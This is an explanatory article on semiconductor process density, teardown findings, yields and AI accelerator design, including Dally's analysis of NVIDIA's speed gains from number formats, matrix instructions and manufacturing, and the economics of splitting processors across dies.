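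Intel's formula is the most practical of these measures for testing a foundry's claim about logic, because anyone with a finished chip and an electron microscope can apply it.

### How dense is N5?

When TSMC presented N5 at a conference in December 2019, it said that N5 was 1.84 times as dense as N7, but its paper gave no transistor dimensions. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* assumed a gate pitch of 48 nanometers and a metal pitch of 30, and calculated a density of 171.3 MTr/mm². That was 1.87 times its figure for N7, so its assumptions and TSMC's ratio seemed to support each other. Other writers got a similar number by multiplying N7's density by TSMC's ratio. Some figures were higher, and a slide from ASML, which makes the industry's lithography machines, put 5-nanometer processes above 180 MTr/mm².

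In 2022 Angstronomics measured the cells. It used electron-microscope images of Apple's A15, an N5 chip that the teardown firm System Plus Consulting had cut open, and read off an average cell height of 210 nanometers and a gate pitch of 51:

1.474 ÷ (210 nm × 51 nm) = 137.6 MTr/mm²

By this measure N5 is 1.52 times as dense as N7, not 1.84 times. TSMC reduced the spacing of the lowest wires by 30%, from 40 to 28 nanometers, but cell height fell by only 12.5%. TSMC used part of the saving to run an extra signal wire through each cell. Its method of separating neighboring cells also required more contacts under the power wires, which made the cells taller.

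TSMC got the 1.84 figure by laying out the same processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, on both processes and comparing the areas. An engineer can lay out a core with small cells or with larger, faster ones, so each process allows a range of combinations of speed and area. TSMC could choose which combination from each process to compare.

A good argument for TSMC's method is that a complete core includes the wiring and the large, complicated cells that Intel's formula reduces to one flip-flop. Angstronomics concedes that this is closer to real use. The method also doesn't always exaggerate the new process's improvement. For N3E, Angstronomics estimates 215 MTr/mm², or 1.56 times the density of N5, close to the 1.6 times that TSMC announced. But a ratio between two cores can't be validly multiplied by a cell density, and doing so helped keep the figure of 171 in circulation.

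Apple's A14, the first chip on N5, seemed to offer an independent check on the density figures. It has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimeters, an average of 134 MTr/mm². Angstronomics argues that phone processors have usually averaged close to the formula's result for their process, so the A14's average supports the 137.6 figure. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) had accepted the higher logic figure and attributed the shortfall to SRAM, because TSMC's SRAM had become only 1.35 times as dense as before.

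TSMC's own description of a typical phone processor, 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog, makes it possible to compare the two explanations. Analog circuits became about 1.2 times as dense. If logic really gained 1.84 times, the new chip would need

0.60 ÷ 1.84 + 0.30 ÷ 1.35 + 0.10 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.63

of the old area, making it 1.58 times as dense. With a logic gain of 1.52, the answer is 1.43 times. Apple's actual gain over its previous chip was 1.49 times, between the two, so the A14 cannot settle the question. The case for 137.6 rests on the measured cells.

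That measurement has weaknesses, because Angstronomics does not name its author, worked from another firm's images and borrowed the flip-flop's width from Intel. But errors of a few nanometers would not raise the density to the old figure of 171 MTr/mm². If both lengths were 2 nanometers shorter, N5 would have 145 MTr/mm². Reaching 171 would require cells only 180 nanometers high, 30 less than measured, and an error that large would exceed the 28-nanometer spacing of the wires in the same images. That spacing agrees with what TSMC has published. Ahmad and Wagner also put N5 at about 138, although they may have relied on the earlier measurement.

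### Why AI processors are less dense

The figure of 137.6 MTr/mm² applies to N5's smallest cells, whose transistors have two fins. The transistors in N5's fast cells have three, which makes the cells 280 nanometers tall, and their gate pitch is 57 nanometers. The same formula gives these cells a density of only 92.3 MTr/mm².

Designers of phone processors use many small cells to keep the die cheap and save power. An AI processor must move data across a much larger die at a high clock speed, so it needs more of the fast cells. It also needs space for links to memory and other chips, and the circuits for these links shrink slowly. NVIDIA's H100, made on a relative of N5, averages between 90 and 100 MTr/mm². Angstronomics calls the match with the fast cells' density a coincidence, and it must be at least partly that, because the average also includes dense SRAM and sparse analog circuits.

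The headline density of a process can therefore be roughly one and a half times the density an AI processor achieves with it. The gain from one process to the next differs less between fast and small cells. N7's fast cells had about 65 MTr/mm², and N5 increased density 1.43 times for fast cells and 1.52 times for small ones.

NVIDIA's Rubin, a newer AI chip than the H100, has 336 billion transistors. Neither of its two processor dies can exceed 858 square millimeters, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If all the transistors are on those two dies, Rubin averages at least 196 MTr/mm², about twice as many as the H100. Moving from N5 to a 3-nanometer process increases density by perhaps 1.6 times in logic and hardly at all in SRAM. To account for the rest, NVIDIA must have used denser cells, changed the mix of circuits or counted transistors differently. Outsiders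 cannot tell which, because the designer supplies the transistor counts.

### What teardowns of the newest chips confirmed

In a *teardown*, a laboratory buys a finished product, removes the chip from its package and photographs the die to identify the main blocks. It then cuts extremely thin slices through the transistors and wires to measure them under an electron microscope. TechInsights has long dominated this business. SemiAnalysis, a competing research firm, published the first results from its own laboratory in June 2026. Both firms sell their detailed measurements, so only some of them are public.

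A few slices cannot represent a whole chip. Ahmad and Wagner, of the SemiAnalysis laboratory, warn that their smallest dimensions are approximate. In the N6 chip, they measured one layer of wires at 43 nanometers instead of the usual 40, probably because the wires were sparse at that spot. A cut meant for the logic of a graphics unit landed in the SRAM beside it, which they noticed only after a chemical analysis.

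The Kirin 9030 is a phone processor designed by Huawei and made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. US-led export controls bar SMIC from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in fewer steps. SMIC had published no roadmap for its newest processes, so observers did not know whether the chip used a 5-nanometer process, a 6-nanometer process or an improved version of SMIC's older process, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

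Both laboratories identified the process as N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it far less scaled than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured a cell height of 228 nanometers and a gate pitch of 57 nanometers, which give a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter. That is 5% denser than TSMC's N6 and 18% less dense than its N5. The two laboratories, which are competitors and have separate equipment, thus agree that SMIC has passed TSMC's 7-nanometer family in density but has not reached 5 nanometers.

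By Intel's formula, the fast cells in Panther Lake, the first laptop processor on Intel's 18A, are 44% denser than SMIC's, although SMIC's lowest wires are closer together, at 32.5 nanometers apart compared with 36. Panther Lake's cells need less height because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer. Multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch doesn't account for this, so it gives almost equal areas, about 1,850 square nanometers for SMIC's chip and 1,800 for Panther Lake.

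Density is also a poor guide to energy use. The small, low-power core in an Apple phone chip does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. It is more than five times as efficient, partly because of Apple's design and partly because of the newer TSMC process.

Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's lower density by stacking layers of logic. In its roadmap, it promises 295 MTr/mm² by 2031, counting the transistors in all the layers above one square millimeter. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that places an N2 die on top of an N3P die, and got 460 MTr/mm² for 2026.

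**Intel.** TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) confirmed the two main features Intel had announced for 18A. Each transistor has four stacked nanosheets, and the power wiring is on the back of the chip.

Intel has also published its cell dimensions, which Tom's Hardware lists. The gate pitch is 50 nanometers, and the cells are 160 nanometers high in the dense version and 180 in the fast one. From these dimensions, Intel's formula gives 184 MTr/mm² for the dense cells and 164 for the fast ones. The dense cells of Intel 3, the earlier process, were 210 nanometers high with the same gate pitch, so density rose 1.31 times, as Intel claimed. But Panther Lake relies heavily on the fast cells, so few of its circuits reach the higher density.

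**TSMC.** TechInsights examined Apple's A20 Pro, the processor of the iPhone 18 Pro, and confirmed that TSMC made it on N2 with gate-all-around transistors. Its public notice gives no density. The A20 Pro's density cannot be calculated as the A14's was, because the transistor count is still blank in the specifications compiled by Sokolovsky (2026) in *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs*. Schilling (2026), in *Apple A20 Pro*, reported that the die is the same size as its predecessor's but contains more hardware, which suggests a higher density but doesn't provide a figure. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals M6 as First-Ever 2nm Chip* (2026), Apple said when it introduced the M6, its first 2-nanometer chip, that the process allowed greater density, but did not say how much.

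The widely cited density figure for N2 is 313 MTr/mm². *Intel's 18A production starts before TSMC’s competing N2 tech*, in Tom's Hardware, attributes it to TechInsights. The figure may have the same flaw as the old one for N5. When Jones wrote for TechInsights in early 2025, he had measured pitches for N3E but not for N2, and he had only TSMC's announced density gain to get from one to the other. If that gain is 1.15–1.2 times, applying it to the Angstronomics figure for N3E gives about 250 MTr/mm² for N2, rather than 313.

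The same article gives 238 for 18A. Jones said at the time that TechInsights had estimated Intel's pitches. The dimensions Intel published give 184, so unless TechInsights uses a different formula, its estimate was almost 30% too high.

Before any of these chips went on sale, Bits&Chips called SRAM density the only basis for comparing N2 with 18A. Even that comparison used the mistaken 0.0175 µm² cell size for N2.

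TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) describes SF2, Samsung's 2-nanometer process, as closer to an evolution of its 3-nanometer process than to a new generation. It also stresses that the first 2-nanometer chips are for phones and laptops. None of these teardowns has yet measured how densely an AI processor can pack the new transistors.

### Production dates

In April 2025 TSMC promised to start mass production of N2 in the second half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. It did so in the fourth quarter, when Intel also began mass production on 18A. Harold reported in *Panther Lake lands on 18A* that Panther Lake was due to ship late that year and become widely available in January 2026.

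The start of mass production does not mean many chips are available. Apple announced the M6 in August 2026 and released the A20 Pro in September, more than eight months after N2 production began. N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% for its 3-nanometer processes, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026). In late July TSMC was producing about 20,000 N2 wafers a month, and it reportedly aims for 120,000 by the end of the year. The revenue share is a better guide to volume than the announced start date, because TSMC reports it to investors every quarter.

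Reports conflict on when A16, the process with backside power, will enter production. TSMC promised the second half of 2026, and 吳 still gave that date in September 2026 in *錢進2奈米世代 黃金打擊線大盤點*, an article in a Taiwanese investment weekly. Other reports have said 2027, as Jones expected in early 2025, although he mentioned talk of an earlier start. Whichever date is right, if A16 follows N2's pattern, no one outside the industry will be able to examine a finished chip until well into 2027.

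Samsung has delayed its 1.4-nanometer process from 2027 to 2029. A two-year delay affects chip designers as well as the foundry, because designers have to choose a process years before their chips ship.

### Yield figures

Yield, the share of dies that work, depends on the size of the die. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the relationship is roughly

**yield ≈ e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)**

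On a process with 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a phone processor of 100 square millimeters would have a yield of 90%, while an AI processor of 800 square millimeters would have a yield of 45%. A yield figure therefore means little without the die size, which is missing from most published figures.

- **TSMC N2:** The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that yields in trial production were well above 60–70%, as MacRumors (2025) reported.
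- **Samsung SF2:** TechInsights puts yields at 50–60%.
- **Intel 18A:** Press reports in early 2025 gave a yield of 10%. Jones cited two sources who called this untrue, and asked which die it referred to and when. Intel disclosed no yields when it presented Panther Lake.

TSMC has published one N2 result with a defined test circuit. Arrays of 256 million bits of SRAM had an average yield above 80% and a peak above 90%. Jones considers these yields excellent for that stage of development, but they cannot be extrapolated directly to a processor. At TSMC's stated memory density, each array covers only about 7 square millimeters. If random defects ruined a fifth of the arrays, practically no die of 800 square millimeters would work. Either the failures included faults that a finished product could tolerate or repair, or the process had to improve greatly before it could produce large dies.

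TSMC has also shown that N2 had fewer defects per unit of area than N3, N5 and N7 did at the same stage. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a chart that gives the defect density only relative to those older processes, so an outsider cannot calculate a yield from it.

A teardown examines only dies that worked, so outsiders cannot check any of these figures directly, but they can look for indirect signs. A foundry with very poor yields would struggle to supply millions of phones. Another sign is a version of a chip sold with one part switched off, which lets the designer use dies with a defect in that part. This may be why Sokolovsky lists the A20 Pro with either three or four efficiency cores.

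### Which claims outsiders can check

Speed and power are almost as hard to verify as yield, because a new chip usually changes the design and the process together. The best exception is Apple's A9 of 2015, which Samsung made on its 14-nanometer process and TSMC on its 16-nanometer process. The two versions ran equally fast, and Samsung's used slightly less power. Jones estimates the speed and power of later processes by starting from that chip and multiplying by the gains each foundry has announced since, and he checks the results against products at a few later nodes. From these estimates he expected 18A to be the fastest 2-nanometer-class process, but the ranking depends mostly on the foundries' own claims.

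The table ranks foundry claims from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Rank | Claim | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transistor type, wiring and cell dimensions | Cut open a chip and measure it |
| 2 | Start of mass production | Wait for products, then follow the foundry's revenue from the process |
| 3 | Logic density | Put measured dimensions for both processes into the same formula |
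| 4 | Density of a whole chip | Divide the transistor count by the die area, relying on the designer for the count |
| 5 | Speed and power | Compare the same design on two processes, which is rarely possible |
| 6 | Yield | Look for indirect signs, such as large shipments |

Even the easiest check requires a finished chip. TSMC's A14 and Intel's 14A are both due to enter mass production in 2028, so for now outsiders can only compare a foundry's statements with one another. Hardwareluxx reported that at one workshop in November 2026, TSMC put A14's density gain over N2P at 22% for transistors in the layout, 23% for logic on the silicon and 25% for the full step between generations.

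## How chip designers turn transistors into arithmetic

Chip designers decide which circuits to build from the transistors that a new manufacturing process provides. Most of the increase in the rated speed of AI processors since 2012 has come from their decisions to build units that multiply whole matrices and to make those units work on numbers with fewer bits.

### The cost of an instruction

Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction from the program, decode it into signals for the right circuits, and fetch the numbers. In a 2023 conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally put the energy for these steps at about 30 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes 1.5 pJ. A GPU that does one multiply-add per instruction uses about 20 times as much energy on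 preparation as on the arithmetic.

NVIDIA responded by putting more arithmetic into each instruction. Dally's figures are for an old 45-nanometer process, but their proportions matter more than the absolute values.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total energy per multiply-add (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 2,000% | 31.5 |
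| Dot product of four pairs | 4 | 6 | 500% | 9.0 |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 | 27% | 2.2 |

Dally gives 22% for the matrix instruction, which is roughly the overhead's share of the total energy (30 of 140 pJ). His other two percentages compare the overhead with the arithmetic alone, which would make this one 27%.

Each multiply-add in the matrix instruction takes one-fourteenth the energy of a separate one, even though the arithmetic itself uses slightly more energy, 1.7 pJ instead of 1.5. All of the saving comes from fetching and decoding one instruction instead of 64. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture in Singapore, Dally said this overhead was down to about 11% in the GPUs NVIDIA was shipping.

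### Inside a matrix unit

NVIDIA's first chip with matrix units was the V100 of 2017. In one clock cycle, each of these units, called tensor cores, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added the product to a third matrix (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Each of the 16 numbers in the result is the sum of four products, so a tensor core needs 64 multipliers.

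Those 64 multiplications use only 32 different input numbers, because each number in one matrix is multiplied by four numbers from the other. Separate multiply-adds would have to fetch 128 inputs. Larger units reuse each input more. When two 8-by-8 matrices are multiplied, as one H100 tensor core probably does each cycle, each input is used in eight products.

This reuse saves energy because moving a number can take more energy than multiplying it. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 pJ. Reading one 32-bit number takes 5 pJ from a small SRAM beside the arithmetic unit, about 50 pJ from a large SRAM spread across the chip, and 640 pJ from ordinary memory outside the chip. Almost all of the energy for reading goes into driving the wires rather than into the memory cells.

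Google's TPUs get the same benefit from a *systolic array*, a grid of multipliers that each hold one of the model's parameters. Input numbers move one step across the grid with every clock pulse, so a whole row of multipliers can use a number after the chip reads it only once.

The matrices in AI training have thousands of rows and columns, so a matrix unit works through them in blocks, adding each block's products to a running total. Rubin's tensor cores process twice as much of each row and column per pass as Blackwell's, so in NVIDIA's example, a multiplication that needs four passes on Blackwell needs two on Rubin.

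A matrix unit is specialized for a kind of arithmetic, not for one particular model. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that the TPU succeeded because Google built it for dense matrix arithmetic in general, and that specialized hardware is worthwhile only while the task it serves remains a large and stable share of the work. Dally made a similar point using DeepSeek V3, a language model from China that changed how the attention step works. A chip hardwired for the older attention method could not have taken advantage of the change.

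### Why shorter numbers cost less

To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication. Doubling the number of bits therefore takes about four times as much circuitry. Addition goes through the bits only once, so the circuitry for it only doubles. Dally's figures for a 45-nanometer process, which use energy values from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, show both patterns.

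| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
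| 32-bit read from small SRAM | 5 | — |
| 32-bit read from off-chip DRAM | 640 | — |

Going from 8-bit to 32-bit integers raises the energy of a multiplication about 16 times but that of an addition only 3 times.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. To multiply two of them, the circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions, so the length of the fraction largely determines the size of the multiplier. The last column below counts the pairs of bits the multiplier combines. The count includes each number's leading bit, which the format doesn't store because it is almost always 1.

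| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Bit pairs per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| FP8, more precise version | 4 | 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| FP8, wider-range version | 5 | 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| NVFP4 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

From FP32 to FP16, the count falls by a factor of 4.8, and the area of the multiplier in Dally's table falls by a factor of 4.7. BF16 has fewer fraction bits than FP16 but covers the same range of sizes as FP32, so very small corrections during training are less likely to round to zero than in FP16.

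A chip gets only part of this saving. The unit still has to add up thousands of products, and it usually keeps the total in a longer format to stop rounding errors from building up. A 32-bit addition takes 0.9 pJ, nearly as much as a 16-bit multiplication. Halving the length of the inputs also halves, rather than quarters, the data that wires and memory have to carry. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that chip makers usually double the rated speed when they halve the number of bits.

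### Block scaling

Four bits allow only 16 combinations. In NVFP4, they represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A scale this coarse works only if it is adjusted to the data.

NVFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 16, and each block has its own scale factor in FP8. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. A scale factor of 0.005 lets the code for 6 represent 0.03. A value of 0.0123 in the same block is 2.46 times the scale factor, so the chip stores it as 2, which represents 0.010. If a whole layer shared one scale factor and the largest number in the layer was 0.8, the scale factor would have to be about 0.13, and 0.0123 would round to zero.

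The scale factor adds 8 bits to every 16 numbers, so an NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits on average. The extra arithmetic takes little energy. NVIDIA built a small research chip that used this kind of scaling for 4-bit integers, and Dally reported that the scaling added 0.8% to the energy used.

Dally also recommends *clipping*, or setting the range below the largest number and storing the few outliers as the top of the range. This makes the outliers less accurate but puts the codes closer together where most of the numbers are. He says well-chosen clipping makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6 bits without it, and small blocks add roughly another bit of accuracy.

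### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally used these ideas to explain how individual NVIDIA chips became about 1,000 times faster in ten years. He compared the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He also included the B200, a Blackwell chip, which he rated at 20,000 trillion.

The later version appears in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, his slides for a November 2024 workshop at the US National Academies, although it is often dated to his Singapore lecture of May 2026.

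| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies instead of one | — | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Ratio of the rated speeds | 1,015× | 5,076× |

The factors multiply to almost exactly the right totals, but Dally did not measure them separately. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, makes clear that the comparison is about inference. The comparison starts with dense 32-bit arithmetic and ends with sparse 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

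For training in 16 bits, the H100's dense rate is 1,000 trillion operations per second. The K20X had no 16-bit arithmetic, so its users had to train in 32 bits, and 3.94 trillion is still the right starting point:

1,000 ÷ 3.94 ≈ 254

Leaving out sparsity and stopping at 16 bits each halve the gain, which reduces it from a thousandfold to about 250 times.

Dally's own factors multiply to 125×, half the true figure. They are 12.5× for instructions, 2.5× for the process, and 4× for the change from 32 to 16 bits, by his rule that halving the bits saves a factor of four. The figures differ because he also credits 4× to the change from 16 to 8 bits, which only doubles the H100's rated speed.

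Del Sozzo and colleagues independently measured growth in dense 16-bit speed across 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs, using 32-bit speed for chips that lacked the 16-bit format. The speed of each year's fastest chips grew by 68.7% a year, or about 190-fold in ten years. They criticize the thousandfold figure for mixing formats, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

The same corrections shrink the 5,000-fold gain even more. Without sparsity, the B200's 20,000 trillion operations per second become 10,000 trillion, or about 2,500 trillion in 16 bits. That is roughly 630 times the K20X's speed, or 320 times per die. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so power rose about fourfold and dense 16-bit speed per watt rose about 160-fold. Developers who can train in 8 or 4 bits gain more.

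His efficiency figure also shows how approximate the factors are. A second die adds speed but does not reduce the energy each operation uses. If the other factors all saved energy, their product should be 1,250, but it is 2,400.

### What the process factor leaves out

In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said he used performance per watt to estimate how much the process contributed. His 2.5× is therefore roughly the factor by which newer silicon reduces the energy needed for the same operation. He noted that the process names, 28 and 4 nanometers, suggest a sevenfold improvement by 2024, but wire spacing had shrunk by a factor of a little less than three.

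Performance per watt does not measure the increase in transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many as the K20X's 7.1 billion, on a die about one and a half times as large. At the K20X's density, the H100 would cover more than 6,000 square millimeters, over seven times the largest area a lithography machine can print. If each operation also took 2.5 times the energy, the chip would draw about 1,750 watts instead of 700.

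Chip designers could build matrix units without newer processes. Google made its first TPU, which had a large matrix unit for 8-bit integers, on a 28-nanometer process like the K20X's. But a 28-nanometer chip could not have held as many 16-bit multipliers as the H100 does.

Dally's area table gives a rough estimate of how much space the H100's tensor-core arithmetic would take up on the K20X's 28-nanometer process. The H100's 528 tensor cores each do 512 multiply-adds per cycle, so they need about 270,000 multipliers with their adders. On the 45-nanometer process, a 16-bit multiplier and adder together take up 3,000 µm². Multiplying that area by the square of 28/45 gives about 310 square millimeters for the whole set, or 610 if the adders are 32-bit. The K20X's entire die was about 560 square millimeters, and it also had to hold memory, control circuits and wiring.

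The manufacturing process therefore accounts for more than a 2.5× gain, though how much more depends on how the comparison is made. The H100's power limit is three times the K20X's 235 watts. With 2.5 times the performance per watt, the old design could have run about 7.5 times as fast within the new limit. Design changes and shorter numbers would then account for the remaining factor of 34 in the total speedup of 254×.

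We can also attribute every added transistor and the faster clock, which rose from 0.73 to about 1.83 GHz, to the manufacturing process. Silicon then contributes 28×, and everything else contributes only 9×. The 28× is an upper limit, because a chip full of K20X-style circuits could not run all of them at that speed within 700 watts.

The two factors also depend on each other. The extra transistors let NVIDIA build more matrix units, but without matrix units and shorter numbers it would have had to use many of those transistors for instruction handling and 32-bit arithmetic.

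### The Accelerator Wall

In 2019 two Princeton engineers proposed a more systematic way to divide the credit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much faster a chip should become because of its silicon alone, given its process, size, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the actual gain by this physical gain:

**specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the silicon**

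A return of 1 means that the new chip is faster only because it has more or better transistors.

| Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips for Bitcoin mining | 510× per unit of area | 1.7× |
| GPUs running video games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Custom video decoders | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest |
| Reprogrammable chips running AlexNet, an image-recognition network | about 24× | up to 6× |

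Specialization usually brought one large gain, when an industry moved to a new kind of chip. Custom Bitcoin mining chips were far better than CPUs from the start, but most of their later improvement came from newer manufacturing processes. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that a fixed task can use a given number of transistors in only so many ways, and that designers soon find the good ones. Neural networks were the exception in their data, with returns from specialization still rising except among the fastest designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those returns to level off as the field matured.

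These results seem to contradict Dally, who attributes only a small share of the gains to the manufacturing process. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Bitcoin mining requires one exact calculation, so designers can't use fewer bits, whereas neural networks tolerate rounding. The newest GPUs in the Princeton study were also from the generation before the V100, so none had tensor cores. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also count the gains from added transistors as manufacturing gains, while Dally's 2.5× leaves them out.

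By their method, the H100's specialization return over the K20X would be between the 9× and 34× calculated above. This is much higher than anything in their table, but it fits their argument that a new kind of circuit brings a large one-time gain. Their forecasts have proved less accurate, because they assumed that 5 nanometers would be the last process, and TSMC has since put two further generations into mass production.

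*Defying Moore*, a later article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, asks how much of the progress in deep-learning chips depends on the process. Its model divides the running time of a program into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. For a language model, the shares are 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving from a 12-nanometer to a 3-nanometer process makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and reduces the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged:

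1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The result is close to Dally's process factor, but it reflects time spent waiting for memory, whereas his reflects energy. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, the program would run only 3.8 times as fast, so the model is of little use for estimating how much the process adds to the peak rate.

The article also simulates an AI processor on the 12-nanometer process. At the largest size a lithography machine can print, the design reaches 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second. On average it trains a set of benchmark models 1.1 times as fast as an H100, because it keeps its arithmetic units busier. But nobody has built this chip, and the comparison uses a 350-watt version of the H100 rated at 756 trillion operations per second. The 700-watt version reaches about 1,000 trillion. Better design can therefore make up for several generations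 of manufacturing, but the size limit kept this 12-nanometer design below the H100's peak rate.

### After 4 bits

Complex instructions have little left to give. If overhead is down to 11%, removing it completely would save about a tenth of the energy.

Shorter formats could still bring gains, but each reduction would help less than the last. Cutting NVFP4's numbers from 4 bits to 2 while keeping the same scale factors would reduce storage from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number, a gain of 1.8× instead of 2×. Smaller multipliers also save less once other parts of the chip use most of the energy. In an experimental NVIDIA accelerator, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and reading, writing and moving data used the rest, so more efficient arithmetic could cut the total by at most 47%.

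Dally nevertheless expects number formats to shrink well below 4 bits, and hinted that future NVIDIA chips would use such formats. He conceded that the next steps would be harder than the change from 32 to 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

Dally suggests storing the logarithm of each number. The chip can then multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms, which needs a much smaller circuit. In his 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is also lower, at 9% compared with 13% for floating point. Adding the products is harder because the chip first has to convert them back from logarithms, but it can postpone most of that work until the end of a long sum. Chip makers have mostly stayed with floating point, which is almost as accurate and more familiar.

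Designers can also give 4-bit arithmetic a larger share of the chip and longer formats a smaller one. Rubin's NVFP4 rate for training is almost nine times its BF16 rate, whereas it would be only four times as high if speed simply doubled whenever the bits halved. NVIDIA's B300, an improved Blackwell chip, is about three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8. The speed of NVIDIA's chips in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, has fallen since it peaked with the H100. NVIDIA can keep shifting chip area this way only until little of the circuitry for longer formats remains.

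In 2024 Dally estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could together still improve efficiency about tenfold, but he did not say how much each would contribute. The number of bits in a number format can be halved only twice more before it reaches one. Each halving would increase operations per joule by at most about as much as TSMC promises over the five years from N3E to A14, a factor of 1.8–2.0.

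## Splitting a processor into several dies

When designers cannot use fewer bits for each number, they can still add multipliers by using more silicon. NVIDIA's H100 is a single die of 814 square millimeters, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. Its successor, Blackwell, therefore uses two dies. Splitting a processor can also reduce waste from manufacturing defects and let designers use cheaper processes for some parts.

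### The reticle limit

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, or *reticle*, and projects its image onto the wafer at one-quarter scale. The mask is 6 inches square, so the image covers at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. The machine repeats this exposure across the wafer, and a die normally has to fit inside one exposure. This *reticle limit* doesn't grow with newer processes, so a die already at the limit can gain transistors only through higher density.

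ASML's next generation of machines, called High-NA, will print finer patterns but halve the area that one exposure can print. They shrink the image eightfold in one direction, which leaves a field of 26 by 16.5 millimeters, as van Gerven (2024) explains in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*. A larger die needs two exposures, and the foundry has to stitch their patterns together. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*, a misalignment of 2 nanometers between the masks changes the size of features at the seam by at least 10%. Keeping circuits away from the seam could reduce clock speed by up to 3% and increase power use by 3%. Engineers at Synopsys reduced the performance loss to about 0.2% by arranging the circuit so that few wires cross the seam.

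ASML is also working on larger masks that would restore the full field. TechSpot reported that ASML plans a pilot line in 2031 and volume production by 2033, whereas TSMC expects to start using High-NA machines for its advanced processes in 2030. For a few years, designers of very large dies may have to choose between stitching exposures together and splitting the die if their process relies on these machines.

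### How much silicon smaller dies save

Defects also make large dies expensive. Foundries rarely publish defect densities, but AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* gives 0.09 defects per square centimeter for TSMC's N7 three quarters after mass production began. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield formula given earlier, which assumes defects fall at random, predicts a yield of 45% for an 8 cm² die and 67% for a 4 cm² die.

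A processor that needs 800 square millimeters of circuits could be made as one die, with a 45% chance of working, or as two dies of 400 square millimeters, each with a 67% chance. The one-die design uses 800 ÷ 0.45, or about 1,780, square millimeters of wafer per working processor. The two-die design uses 800 ÷ 0.67, or about 1,190, which is a third less. The saving depends on testing the dies before joining them. If the factory joined untested dies, both would work in 0.67 × 0.67 = 45% of the packages, the same as for the single die.

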